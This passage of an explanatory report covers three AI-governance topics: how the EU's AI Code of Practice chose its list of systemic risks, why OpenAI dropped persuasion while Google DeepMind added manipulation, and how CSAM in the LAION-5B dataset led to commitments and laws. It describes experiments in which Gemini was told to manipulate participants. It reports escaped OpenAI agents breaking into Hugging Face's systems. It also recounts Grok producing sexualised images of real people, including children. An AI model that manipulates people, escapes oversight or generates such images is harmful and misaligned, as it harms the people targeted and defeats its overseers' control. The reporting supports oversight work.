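- The Digital Markets Act applies to a few very large companies, and does not require them to assess risks to fundamental rights.

These laws mostly regulate companies that use models or run platforms, whereas the Code covers companies that make models. There are also laws against hacking and biological weapons, but the experts did not treat those laws as a reason to remove those risks.

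The signatories of the joint letter, among them the children's rights group 5Rights, the Ada Lovelace Institute and CDT Europe, also objected to the treatment of CSAM and NCII. Neither had ever been mandatory. In November the experts had only asked how to deal with them, and CDT Europe had answered that they should be systemic risks. The December draft would have committed the Code's signatories to considering them, but in March the experts weakened this to "potential consideration". The letter quoted the 2025 edition of the scientific report that Bengio chairs, which counts CSAM, NCII and biased outputs among the well-established harms of general-purpose AI. That counted in favour of all three under the coverage test the experts had set out three months earlier.

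EU legislators later addressed CSAM and NCII in part through rules outside the Code. From 2 December 2026, an amendment to the AI Act bans AI systems that generate either kind of material, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a report for the Chinese business news service Yicai.

### Did the list come from the companies?

Hugging Face was more concerned about the risks that the experts had kept. In its comments on the November draft, it argued that the experts had followed categories that several large developers already used in their safety frameworks. It understood that this would make those developers more willing to sign. But it said that this also made it harder for outsiders to get their concerns included, and that a few companies had chosen and defined the categories without external scrutiny. Hugging Face wanted more attention to failures of widely used AI in critical settings,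 such as a global outage caused by AI-written code.

Hugging Face repeated the objection in March, in *EU AI Act* (2025). Of the four remaining risks, it accepted only cyber offence as concrete, and it suggested making the other three optional at least until the Code's next review. It considered loss of control "closer to a science-fiction scenario" than to a plausible hazard. It also argued that small, open developers could not show they had taken proper care over risks when scientists disagreed about how to measure them. Hugging Face hosts such developers' models, so it had a commercial interest in this argument, but the practical difficulty was real.

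Sixteen months after Hugging Face's comment about science fiction, escaped OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face's own systems, so its view of loss of control is now outdated. Some evidence supports its separate complaint about where the list came from. The established-practice test favoured anything that large developers already measured. According to the joint letter, the experts also argued in their online explainer that the March version would simplify compliance because it followed an approach "many companies are already using". The signatories replied that only one of the company frameworks mentioned in the explainer meaningfully addressed human rights and CSAM, and that many, including Meta's and Google's, left out bias and discrimination.

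The companies did not simply dictate the list, however. In July 2025 the experts kept manipulation as a mandatory risk, even though it is not among the three categories that OpenAI has tracked since April of that year. Some of the overlap may also exist because developers and drafters had read the same research.

It is hard to tell from the consultation figures who had the most influence. The Commission received 427 submissions before the drafting began, 354 on the November draft and 336 on the December draft. These were comments, not votes, and the experts did not publish how many respondents wanted to keep or remove discrimination as a listed risk. The experts usually cited "stakeholder feedback" without naming anyone.

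There is better evidence that companies had more access. The experts held workshops for model providers throughout the process. In *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (March 2025), the European Commission promised further dedicated workshops for providers and member states, and said the chairs also planned to invite civil society groups and companies that build on the models to separate workshops. Torchio and Goodgeri report that Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, found that industry had privileged access to meetings with the Commission. They also report that experts in the working groups noticed a loss of transparency around the time of the third draft, in which discrimination became an optional risk.

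Access gave the companies an opportunity to influence the list, but none of this evidence shows that a company asked for discrimination to be made optional. The drafters may have made it optional without being asked, because a voluntary code achieves little if the main developers refuse to sign it, and most of those developers did not treat discrimination as a risk of this kind. The joint letter expressed a similar suspicion, describing the chairs as "under huge pressure" to minimise the Code and gain as many signatures as possible.

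### The final list

The final Code came out almost ten weeks after the deadline in the AI Act. Appendix 1.4 contains the four specified risks. Appendix 1.1 repeats the five kinds of harm named in Article 3(65), from public health to society as a whole, and then gives examples of risks to consider:

- major accidents, and harm to critical infrastructure and other critical sectors;
- damage to public mental health;
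- discrimination, invasions of privacy, and limits on free expression and access to information;
- harm to the environment and to non-human welfare;
- threats to democracy and to economic security;
- concentration of power;
- content that is false, illegal, hateful, violent or likely to radicalise people, with CSAM and NCII named specifically.

Public mental health and concentration of power had not been in any of the drafts. Non-human welfare had been on the optional list since December. The experts had mentioned surveillance and human agency in November and December but left both out from March onwards. They published explanations with the December and March changes but not with the final list, so it is unclear who persuaded them to add the new examples.

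The critics of the March draft had won a partial concession. Signatories now had to draw on the examples when listing the risks their model might pose, whereas previously the examples were only for "potential consideration". The experts also kept "discriminatory bias" on a separate list of model tendencies that can give rise to systemic risks.

But they did not remove the distinction between mandatory risks and the rest, although Torchio and Goodgeri praised the final Code for doing so. A company still decides for itself whether an example meets the conditions in Article 3(65). If it reads "specific" as the experts did in March, it can consider discrimination, conclude that weaker models discriminate too, and go no further. Carey (2025) argues in *Regulating Uncertainty* that the AI Act lets private companies make key decisions about what counts as systemic, which describes the examples well.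 For the four specified risks, the experts decided this in advance, though companies still define their own tiers.

### Who signed, and who enforces it

The list applies only to companies that sign the Code. In December 2024 the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, suggested that the list might belong in the Office's guidelines instead, because "systemic risk" has to mean the same thing for every provider. The list stayed in the Code.

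About 26 companies had signed the code by 1 August 2025, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). The European Commission's web page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 signatories in September 2026, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI had signed only the safety chapter. The Commission does not explain why its list is shorter. The drafters expected the safety chapter to apply to only 5 to 15 providers worldwide, so the four risks probably make no practical difference to many of the signatories.

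Meta refused to sign, and Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list of signatories. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that companies that do not sign must show in another way that they comply with the Act. They still have to assess systemic risks, but could try to argue that one of the four mandatory risks is not systemic in their case. Signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines, according to *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, August 2025).

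The duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Models that were already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply, according to Hill's *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). The Commission can now evaluate models, restrict access to them, and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026).

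It has few people to do this. Stan reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026) that the evaluation unit had 36 staff. When the Code came out, its drafters called for 100 in the AI Office's safety unit alone. The Hugging Face intrusion happened weeks before the new powers took effect. 高 reports that Brando Benifei, one of Parliament's lead negotiators on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the intrusion from a company's blog post.

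According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to model providers on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers began. Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* that by October the Commission was facing criticism over the pace and resourcing of enforcement. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said the EU would keep enforcing its rules.

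## Why did OpenAI drop persuasion while Google DeepMind added manipulation?

OpenAI and Google both signed the Code of Practice, which requires them to assess harmful manipulation. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion under its own framework on 15 April 2025, five weeks after the Code's third draft had listed manipulation as a risk that companies must assess. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, added harmful manipulation to its framework on 22 September, about ten weeks after the final Code came out.

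Persuasion is any attempt to change what someone believes or does. DeepMind's researchers use "manipulation" to mean persuasion that gets around a person's ability to reason, for instance by creating false urgency. A model that persuades people with honest arguments is not manipulating them.

### What OpenAI tracked in 2023

OpenAI said in an update for the UK's 2023 summit that it intended to track persuasion. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), published that December, made persuasion one of four tracked categories, alongside cybersecurity, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. OpenAI described the four as the minimum set of "tripwires" for any catastrophe it could reasonably envision.

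OpenAI was worried about cost. Strong persuasion usually takes a lot of human effort, such as a one-to-one conversation with a campaigner, and a model could supply it for almost nothing. OpenAI therefore graded models by the human persuaders they could match:

- low, if the model is about as persuasive as a low-quality article;
- medium, if it matches typical human writing, such as an opinion piece in a reputable newspaper;
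- high, if it matches someone who can change opinion across a whole country;
- critical, if it can convince almost anyone to act against their own interests.

Under the 2023 rules, OpenAI could release a model only if it scored medium or lower once safeguards were in place. By April 2025 its recent models had reached medium for persuasion, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). If a model had reached the next level, OpenAI would have had to find safeguards that lowered the score, or not release the model.

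### Applying the new criteria

In the 2025 version, OpenAI introduced its five criteria for a Tracked Category and wrote that persuasion risks "do not fit" them. It did not specify which ones persuasion failed, but it is possible to go through them:

- Plausible: there must be an identifiable path from the capability to severe harm. OpenAI had described one in 2023, when it called a critical-level model a powerful weapon for controlling nation-states and extracting secrets. Persuasion seems to pass.
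- Measurable: tests must closely track the potential for severe harm. Researchers can measure whether a conversation changed someone's mind, but it is much harder to work out from this whether a model could swing an election. This one is doubtful.
- Severe: OpenAI counts deaths, grave injuries and dollars, and a rigged election has no obvious cost in any of them unless it leads to something like a war or an economic crisis.
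- Net new: propaganda is old, but nearly free one-to-one persuasion is not, so persuasion arguably passes.
- Instantaneous or irremediable: opinions usually change slowly, and people can change them back. Persuasion probably fails, except where the winner of a manipulated election makes the next one impossible.

The last criterion probably mattered most. Severity alone is a weak explanation for dropping persuasion, because OpenAI's 2023 definition of catastrophic risk already referred to hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and OpenAI included persuasion on its list then.

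OpenAI could have kept persuasion in the framework as a Research Category, even though the category did not meet the criteria. In the same revision, it moved nuclear and radiological capabilities to its Research Categories, partly because it could not fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. But it removed persuasion altogether. OpenAI had tested for deception and social engineering as part of persuasion, and it now mentions deception under "Undermining Safeguards" and social engineering under "Long-range Autonomy". Neither heading covers a model's influence on public opinion.

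### Where OpenAI moved the risk

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists three other ways the company would deal with persuasion: the Model Spec (its published rules for how its models should behave), limits on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse, including influence operations. OpenAI also argued that many of the problems need society-wide solutions. It gave two examples of its own contribution, which were its work with C2PA, an industry body that sets standards for recording where digital content came from, and its support for state legislation on the subject in Florida and California.

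These measures suit some kinds of persuasion better than others. Investigators can find a network of fake accounts by watching how people use a product, but could hardly have found it by testing the model before release. A record of where content came from does little for someone who knows they are talking to a chatbot and is persuaded anyway. The change also affects when OpenAI has to decide. OpenAI has to test for a Tracked Category before it releases a model, whereas investigators can only look for misuse once people are using it.

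### DeepMind's threshold

DeepMind builds its framework around critical capability levels, each of which is the minimum set of capabilities a model would need to cause severe harm in a particular way if nobody added safeguards. In Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), version 3.0, a model reaches the level for harmful manipulation if, as people interact with it, it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in particular high-stakes settings. It must also be reasonable to expect severe additional harm compared with a world without generative AI. DeepMind does not put a number on "severe".

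If a model reaches this level, DeepMind has to write a safety case, an argument that its safeguards have reduced the risk enough. An internal governance body must approve the case before DeepMind releases the model externally. DeepMind classes manipulation as a form of misuse, so its main concern is people using a model to manipulate others. It calls the level "exploratory" because research on manipulation as a severe risk is at an early stage.

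DeepMind agreed with much of OpenAI's reasoning. It recommended only moderate security against the theft of a highly manipulative model because it expected the harm to develop relatively slowly and society to be able to defend itself. OpenAI's criteria keep a risk off its list for much the same reasons. DeepMind used those reasons to decide how much protection a listed risk needs, so the two companies could interpret the evidence the same way and still produce different lists.

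OpenAI and Google DeepMind disagree more about what a framework is for. Sandhini Agarwal, a safety researcher at OpenAI, told Axios that OpenAI's framework was meant "to focus on catastrophic risks" and did not represent all of the company's safety work. A short list makes it easier to test each risk thoroughly. But a slow harm is easier to correct only if someone notices it, and OpenAI removed the regular test that might have shown its models becoming more persuasive.

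Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published on 17 April 2026, kept the wording of the manipulation level. It raised the security recommended for that level to guard against insiders and well-resourced criminals, but did the same for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. It also introduced lower "tracked" levels for harm that is significant but not severe. Weapons threats and misalignment (a model acting against its developers' intentions) each got one, but manipulation did not. DeepMind also stopped calling its approach to misalignment exploratory, which left manipulation as the only level with that label.

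The Code may have prompted DeepMind's addition. The company used the Code's name for the risk, and version 3.0 of its framework contains the EU's terms "systemic risk" and "high-impact capabilities". But DeepMind's researchers had published a classification of AI manipulation in 2024, well before the Code was finished, so the company had its own reasons to be interested. DeepMind's list of documents that informed its framework omits the Code but includes OpenAI's April revision, so DeepMind added manipulation knowing that OpenAI had just dropped persuasion.

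### Can anyone measure manipulation?

Google DeepMind added manipulation to its list before publishing test results for it. The first results appeared in its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* in November 2025, and *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) gave a fuller account the following March.

The researchers ran nine experiments with 10,101 people in the UK, the United States and India. Each participant rated a choice about public policy, investment or food supplements on a scale from 0 to 100. About a third then read a set of cards that favoured one side. The rest discussed the choice for at least five exchanges with Gemini 3 Pro, which the researchers had secretly given a side to argue for. For half of these participants, they also told the model to use manipulative tactics, and for the other half they told it not to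 deceive anyone or make up misinformation.

Everyone then rated the choice again and had opportunities to act on it. In Britain, for example, someone might have discussed whether the police should use live facial recognition in public. The researchers then asked whether they would sign a petition, and whether they would give up part of a £3 bonus to support a campaign group. (The group was fictitious, and participants learned this at the end.)

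The table compares the model with the cards.

| Topic | Strengthened an existing view | Reversed a view | Agreed to a petition or a consultation | Put their own bonus money in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | Both versions of the model did better than the cards, and the manipulative one did best | Both did better | No significant difference | Both did better |
| Public policy | Both did better | Both did better | Both did better | No significant difference |
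| Health | The version not told to manipulate did worse than the cards | The manipulative version did best | No significant difference | No significant difference |

Gemini can therefore change people's minds, and sometimes what they do with small amounts of money. It is less clear that manipulation caused these changes. In the policy experiments, the model used manipulative tactics in 30.3% of its replies when told to and in 8.8% when not, but the two versions did not differ significantly in their effect on participants. Some tactics may have backfired. Participants were less likely to move towards the model's position in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely where it disparaged other groups or made people doubt their surroundings. These are only correlations, and the researchers did not adjust them for the number of comparisons they made.

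Another AI model can count manipulative tactics quickly and cheaply, and Akbulut and colleagues had suggested that such counts might serve as a test before release if they predicted how many people a model would sway. The counts didn't predict this consistently, so developers would still need to run studies with people. They would probably need to do so in several fields and countries, since the results for one topic did not carry over to the others and Indian participants differed from British or American ones in 22 of 24 comparisons. OpenAI had explained in 2025 that it was releasing models more often and needed tests that could keep up, and a study of 10,000 people is hard to repeat for every release.

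The experiments also can't show whether Gemini is close to DeepMind's threshold. Researchers can't ethically cause severe harm to measure it, so participants risked a few dollars at most. The researchers measured opinions right after the conversation, so they don't know how long the changes lasted, and OpenAI's criterion about irremediable harm depends on that. They acknowledge that some of the effect in finance may have come from participants understanding the investments better after discussing them. They did not test using AI to write propaganda, which is closer to the influence operations OpenAI monitors.

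Independent studies suggest that AI models can also persuade people with facts. Akbulut and colleagues summarise large experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), who found that models persuaded people mainly by giving them a lot of factual information. Larger models had no great advantage, and tailoring messages to the individual had only small effects, although an earlier study by Matz and colleagues (2024) found that tailored messages worked much better. Lin and colleagues (2025) found that AI agents could win over voters in the United States, Canada and Poland with relevant facts and evidence. If facts are what persuades people, a model could influence an election without using any of the tactics DeepMind counts as manipulation. OpenAI's old persuasion category would have covered that model, but DeepMind's manipulation level might not, so it only partly replaces what OpenAI removed.

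Hackenburg and colleagues, and Schoenegger and colleagues in a 2026 study, also found that models could be more persuasive than political consultants and people with a financial incentive to persuade. On OpenAI's 2023 scale, this is arguably above medium, which required a model only to match typical human writing or an ordinary person in conversation, but it is still well short of critical.

### Arguments about the removal

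OpenAI's decision had defenders as well as critics. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) quoted an anonymous AI safety researcher from outside the company who thought it reasonable to deal with disinformation through the terms of service. The researcher said persuasion was hard to test before release and less clear-cut than helping with a chemical weapon or a cyberattack. DeepMind's results largely support the point about testing. Persuasion can also do good. Researchers at Cornell and MIT found that conversations with chatbots led people to question conspiracy theories. But OpenAI tracks biology and cybersecurity, which also have good uses.

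Courtney Radsch, who works on AI ethics at the Brookings Institution, objected that OpenAI had ignored context. She argued that persuasion might be "existentially dangerous" to children, people who know little about AI, or people living under authoritarian governments. OpenAI's definition of severe harm handles such cases poorly, because the harm to a child badly misled by a chatbot may not count until there are thousands of similar cases. OpenAI said it would keep studying how its models affect emotional well-being, but outside this framework.

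Other critics questioned OpenAI's motives. Oren Etzioni, who founded an organisation that fights AI-manipulated content, wondered whether the company was simply pursuing revenue. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology said it would be troubling if companies gave risks lower priority just as AI systems were "inching up" on them. The Medium scores for persuasion fit her description. But OpenAI had also changed its rules to allow the release of a model at the High level with sufficient safeguards, so keeping persuasion on the list would not have automatically blocked a release.

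OpenAI had a commercial reason to drop persuasion, but there is no direct evidence that this influenced its decision. It can train a model to refuse dangerous questions about viruses without making the model much less useful to most people. Persuasive writing, however, is part of ordinary work such as job applications and advertising, so a safeguard that weakened it would annoy many customers.

### The search for unnamed risks

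Another change OpenAI made in 2025, which attracted less attention, concerned its search for "unknown unknowns", meaning catastrophic risks that nobody had yet put in a category. In the 2023 framework, OpenAI had admitted that its list of categories was "almost certainly not exhaustive" and promised to keep looking for such risks. It planned to follow new research, watch for misuse, and regularly consider whether to add a category. In a statement on Senator Chuck Schumer's website, Aleksander Madry of OpenAI included this search among the main parts of the framework.

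OpenAI also asked the public to identify unusual but plausible dangers. In *Frontier risk and preparedness*, it offered the ten best submissions $25,000 each in credits for using its models.

This commitment is missing from the 2025 version. OpenAI's change log has 12 items and records that the company was giving lower priority to safety drills, but it does not mention dropping the search. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (writing as thezvi) warned readers that the log was incomplete.

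OpenAI's 2025 framework allows for new risks, but it is better suited to judging those that someone has already proposed. OpenAI said it would review its Tracked Categories periodically and draw on outside researchers. Its staff may well have kept looking for unfamiliar dangers, but the company no longer promised to do so. A newly discovered hazard would probably fail the requirement that it be measurable, since nobody would have had time to build a test. It could become a Research Category, but only if someone at OpenAI had noticed it and argued for it. For people who study neglected risks, the end of the promise to look for new dangers may be a greater loss than the removal of persuasion, which at least remained well known.

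DeepMind also promises, in less detail, to keep assessing whether severe risks might arise in other areas. Listing manipulation as exploratory let it include the risk before it had a reliable test.

### Manipulation returns in a separate document

On 28 May 2026, 13 months after dropping persuasion, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers harmful manipulation. Its definition of harmful manipulation includes influence operations and election interference, which OpenAI had moved to its usage policies the year before. The framework also has a much lower threshold for severe harm, a category that includes contributing to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage in a single incident.

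The Code is almost certainly the reason, since the document covers the same four risks. OpenAI (2026) said in the announcement that the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation for managing the most serious risks.

OpenAI also seems to have borrowed wording from DeepMind. DeepMind had described its manipulation level as exploratory and "subject to further research", and had said it "may be substantially changed over time". OpenAI used all three expressions for its own approach, and gave the field's "nascency" as the reason where DeepMind had called the research "nascent". But DeepMind was describing a threshold it had defined, while OpenAI wrote that "this risk tier" might change even though it hadn't published one.

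Because of the Code, OpenAI has publicly named manipulation again, but it has not published a level at which it would act. DeepMind has published such a level, along with the materials for its experiments. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) says other researchers can use these materials to run the same kind of study. OpenAI could start with those materials, but it would still have to decide how much influence over people's beliefs is too much.

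## How did child sexual abuse material in training data lead to commitments and laws?

AI companies such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind have much less room to disagree about child sexual abuse material (CSAM) than about persuasion, because possessing even one image is a crime in the United States and most other countries. In December 2023, a researcher at Stanford University showed that a dataset behind popular image generators linked to about a thousand confirmed abuse images. Its publisher took it offline at once, and ten companies signed commitments four months later. Lawmakers did not pass laws against the tools that generate such images until 2026, and they did so mostly for other reasons.

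### Why earlier warnings changed little

LAION, a German non-profit, publishes datasets for training AI models on images. Each entry is a link to an image on the web, with the text that accompanied it, and LAION doesn't store the images themselves. In August 2021 it released LAION-400M, which had about 400 million entries. Within weeks, Birhane and colleagues (2021) reported in *Multimodal datasets* that it contained explicit material, including images of rape, pornography and racist slurs.

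The audit had some effect. When Google presented its image generator Imagen in May 2022, its researchers acknowledged the harmful content in LAION-400M and decided not to release the model to the public yet. But LAION had already published LAION-5B, a successor more than ten times as large, and Stability AI used it to train Stable Diffusion. LAION's leaders knew they might have scraped abuse images and had discussed it in public chats, according to a 404 Media report in the AI Incident Database.

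The auditors had found mostly offensive but legal material. *Into the LAIONs Den* (2023), a later audit, summarised the earlier findings as explicit images, pornography and "malign stereotypes". Nobody had to delete a dataset for containing those. Academics also risked committing a crime if they opened suspicious files to look for CSAM.

Others were warning about what the models could produce. In March 2023 the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds and removes abuse images, found a guide to generating them with a mainstream AI model, and in May it found another that explained how to train models on existing abuse images. That June, *Generative ML and CSAM*, a joint report by the Stanford Internet Observatory and the child-safety non-profit Thorn, attributed the problem largely to rapid progress in open-source models, which anyone can download and alter.

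Developers could treat all this as misuse by criminals. United States law was also less clear on purely synthetic images than on photographs. The Supreme Court had ruled in 2002 that Congress could not ban computer-generated images simply because they appeared to show children, although obscene ones remained illegal.

The warnings did reach the White House. President Biden's executive order on AI of 30 October 2023 asked officials to identify ways to prevent generative AI from producing CSAM or intimate images of real people without their consent. The order came seven weeks before the Stanford study of training data, so the study can't have been what first put CSAM on the US government's AI agenda.

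### Searching LAION-5B without looking at it

David Thiel, the Stanford Internet Observatory's chief technologist, told Tech Policy Press in *Exposing the rotten reality of AI training data* that he had spent more than three years there building technology to analyse social media and working on child safety. For *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023), he needed a way to search billions of links without viewing the linked content.

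LAION had already scored each entry for how likely the image was to be unsafe, so Thiel began with the highest-scoring entries. Software then compared the images still online with databases of known CSAM. These databases hold hashes, which are short codes calculated from a file. A cryptographic hash matches only exact copies, while a perceptual hash, such as Microsoft's PhotoDNA, also matches resized or compressed copies.

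Hashes can identify only abuse images already recorded in a database, so Thiel also looked for entries that closely resembled the matches and used a classifier, a model trained to recognise abuse images. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection, whose analysts review such material, checked the results where possible. Stanford's researchers did not view the images. They reported the matches to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the US clearing house for such reports.

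Thiel counted 3,226 suspected entries, and outside checks confirmed 1,008 of them. He expected the true number to be much higher because many links had stopped working since LAION collected them, the hash databases were incomplete, and LAION's safety scores missed some explicit images. He had also started only in September and covered a small part of the dataset.

Only about one in every 1.8 million entries was suspected abuse material, so it is hard to say how much these entries affected the models. Thiel thought they probably had some influence, particularly where the same victim's image appeared repeatedly. But a model that has learned from legal pictures of children and from adult pornography may be able to combine the two. Removing every abuse image from the training data would protect the victims from further use of their images, but it might not prevent the model from producing new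 abuse images.

The study still established enough to force a response. "If you have downloaded that full dataset," Thiel told 404 Media, "then yes, you absolutely have CSAM", unless you had taken extraordinary measures to prevent it. A company could blame offenders for misusing its model, but it now had to worry that it might possess CSAM itself.

### The withdrawal and the promises

LAION took both datasets offline as the study came out. In August 2024 it released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, after comparing its entries with lists from the IWF, the Canadian centre and Stanford. It removed 2,236 links, including the 1,008 that Thiel's partners had confirmed. The cleaning improved the dataset but relied mainly on lists of known material, so links to unknown abuse images could have stayed in.

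The models were harder to withdraw. Thiel had recommended that companies stop distributing models based on Stable Diffusion 1.5, a version popular for making explicit images, unless they had proper safeguards. Eight months later, in August 2024, the AI company Runway removed its copy from Hugging Face, saying it was retiring models it no longer maintained. By then people had downloaded the model millions of times, and nobody could take those copies back.

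Three sets of voluntary measures followed in 2024. The first was Safety by Design, which Thorn drew up with All Tech Is Human, a non-profit responsible-technology network. Amazon, Anthropic, Civitai, Google, Meta, Metaphysic, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Stability AI signed it on 23 April. In July the US standards agency, NIST, published the second, a guide to 12 risks of generative AI and what organisations might do about them. The White House announced the third in September.

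| Measure | What it asked for | Who checked |
|---|---|---|
| Safety by Design, April 2024 | Keep CSAM out of training data, and keep images of children apart from adult sexual content. Test models for abuse, and don't host or promote tools built for it | The companies agreed to publish reports on their own progress |
| NIST's generative AI profile, July 2024 | Check training data for obscene content, and filter outputs for CSAM and non-consensual intimate images (NCII) | Nobody, since the profile is optional guidance |
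| White House commitments, September 2024 | Source data responsibly, test models against producing sexual abuse images, and remove nude images from training data where appropriate | Nobody outside the companies |

Adobe, Anthropic, Cohere, Microsoft and OpenAI made all the White House commitments. Common Crawl, a non-profit whose web archive had been LAION's source of links, made only the commitment about data.

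None of these measures included an outside audit or a penalty. A company's own report can still be useful, because a regulator or court may take an interest in a false claim. But outsiders could not repeat Thiel's search on the training data of most commercial models, because the developers don't publish it. Axios' *Child abuse images found in AI training data* (2023) pointed out when the study appeared that CSAM was an extreme case of a wider problem, which is that developers often keep no clear record of what they train on, or don't share it.

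NIST's profile has the clearest link to the study. It cites the Stanford Internet Observatory's announcement, *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*, and uses the same phrase, "hundreds of known images", to warn about CSAM in training datasets. NIST was also carrying out Biden's executive order, so it would probably have listed the risk anyway, but the study gave it a reason to write about training data as well as outputs. Safety by Design might also have covered the risk without the study, because Thorn had been working with Stanford on AI-generated abuse images since at least the first half of 2023.

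### Why companies acted quickly

Existing criminal law mattered most, because it meant nobody had to establish that the hazard was severe or wait for a court to decide whether it counted as harm. LAION could not argue that the benefits of its dataset outweighed a few thousand illegal links, as it might have if the complaint had been about stereotypes.

Governments and charities had been building hash databases for years to find abuse images on websites and on suspects' devices. Britain's police database holds millions of files, and officers can check a phone against it in about 15 seconds. Thiel could use similar technology to count abuse images in training data. There was no equivalent for persuasion, so measuring it took large studies of people.

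Organisations were also ready to act on the results. The Canadian centre could verify matches, the American centre could receive reports, and Thorn already knew what it wanted companies to do. A researcher who found a similarly serious but unfamiliar hazard might have spent a year looking for someone to confirm it.

These advantages applied mainly to training data. A generated image is new, so its hash won't be in any database. Criminal law also made testing harder, because asking a model for CSAM could be a crime, whereas a developer can ask its model to help with a cyberattack to see if it is able to. Companies have therefore often had to test separately for sexual content and images of children, and infer from the results whether a model could produce CSAM. Britain has begun to address this. The government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* describes a new power to let approved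 organisations possess abuse-image generators for purposes such as testing.

### Adult intimate images

Sexual deepfakes of adults are a useful comparison because the technology is nearly the same and the warnings came earlier. In late 2017, a Reddit user became known for putting celebrities' faces on the bodies of pornographic actors. Britain took more than eight years after that to make it a crime to create such an image of an adult without consent, though sharing one had been illegal since January 2024.

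An adult nude is legal or illegal depending on whether the person consented. Software can't determine that from the image, so victims have to do much of the work of identifying images shared without consent. Since 2021, a service called StopNCII has let adults make a hash of an intimate image on their own device and send only the hash to participating platforms, which can then block copies. This helps only people who know the image exists, and it doesn't cover sites that refuse to take part.

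Governments could be slow to bring laws into force even after lawmakers had passed them. Parliament passed the British offence of creating intimate images in summer 2025, but ministers did not bring it into force until February 2026, after a scandal over the chatbot Grok. Wiggin's *Non-consensual Intimate Images* (2026) says the scandal prompted the move. Because the law had been ready for months, this is one of the clearest cases of an incident speeding up recognition.

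Public pressure can partly make up for what adult non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) lacks. South Korea made it a crime to possess or view sexual deepfakes in September 2024, weeks after an outcry over groups sharing them on Telegram. In May 2025 the United States passed the Take It Down Act, which made it a crime to publish intimate images without consent, including AI-generated ones. The Act also gave platforms a year to set up a system for removing such images within 48 hours of a complaint.

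However, adult NCII appeared alongside CSAM on AI risk lists. Biden's order and NIST's profile both paired the two, as did the EU Code of Practice, from the open question in its first draft to its final list of examples. Adult victims may have benefited from that pairing, since few officials would object to an entry that also protected children. The clearest difference was in the companies' promises. Safety by Design covered only children, and the White House commitments, which covered adults, came five months later.

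### The Grok scandal

In late 2025 and early 2026, users of the social network X asked Grok, the chatbot built by Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress people in photographs, including children. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) puts the number of CSAM images at 23,000 or more. The figure comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, which extrapolated from a sample and counted sexualised images that appeared to show children. Some may not meet a legal definition of CSAM, but even a small fraction of them would far exceed the number Thiel had confirmed in LAION-5B.

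xAI was not among the companies that signed Safety by Design in April 2024. It had signed the EU Code's safety chapter, but X had firmer duties under the Digital Services Act. According to Vergnolle, none of X's three annual risk reports under that law mentioned Grok as a risk, and one of them rated the spread of CSAM a "low risk item". She also cites internal documents suggesting that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025.

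CSAM was therefore already a recognised risk when the scandal began, and X had assessed it. The assessment focused on age checks and minors' access to the platform, which are sensible concerns for a social network but don't cover its built-in image generator. Vergnolle argues that X should have included Grok because it is either part of X's service or a related system. If she is right, the failure was in how X applied the list.

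X at first warned that users who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face consequences. In mid-January it said it had blocked Grok from editing photos of real people to put them in revealing clothing. The British regulator Ofcom opened an investigation that month and could fine X up to 10% of its worldwide revenue or £18 million, whichever is greater (Indonesia Tribune, *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes*, 2026). Ofcom (2026) gave an update on the case in October. The European Commission's investigation was still open on 3 December.

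Vergnolle notes that xAI was also accused of training Grok on CSAM. If a court found this to be true, it would mean that a major developer had failed to do what ten others had promised nearly two years before the scandal.

### The law in December 2026

Britain and the EU have both legislated against tools that generate these images, but they hold different people responsible.

In the UK, it was already illegal to make or possess AI-generated CSAM, but not to possess a model adapted to produce it. Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it an offence in England and Wales to make, adapt, possess or supply a "thing" for creating such images, with a maximum sentence of five years. Parallel sections cover Scotland and Northern Ireland. The government promises in its factsheet that the offence "will not criminalise AI developers". The offence is meant for people who, for example,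 train an ordinary model on abuse images or on pictures of a particular child.

According to Osborne Clarke's *Online Safety* (2026), the Act became law on 29 April 2026 and also contains an offence covering generators of adult intimate images and a 48-hour deadline for removing such images. In August the official text still marked section 72, which contains the CSAM offence, as not yet in force. In October the Home Office published *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026), guidance for police on the offences that cover adult images.

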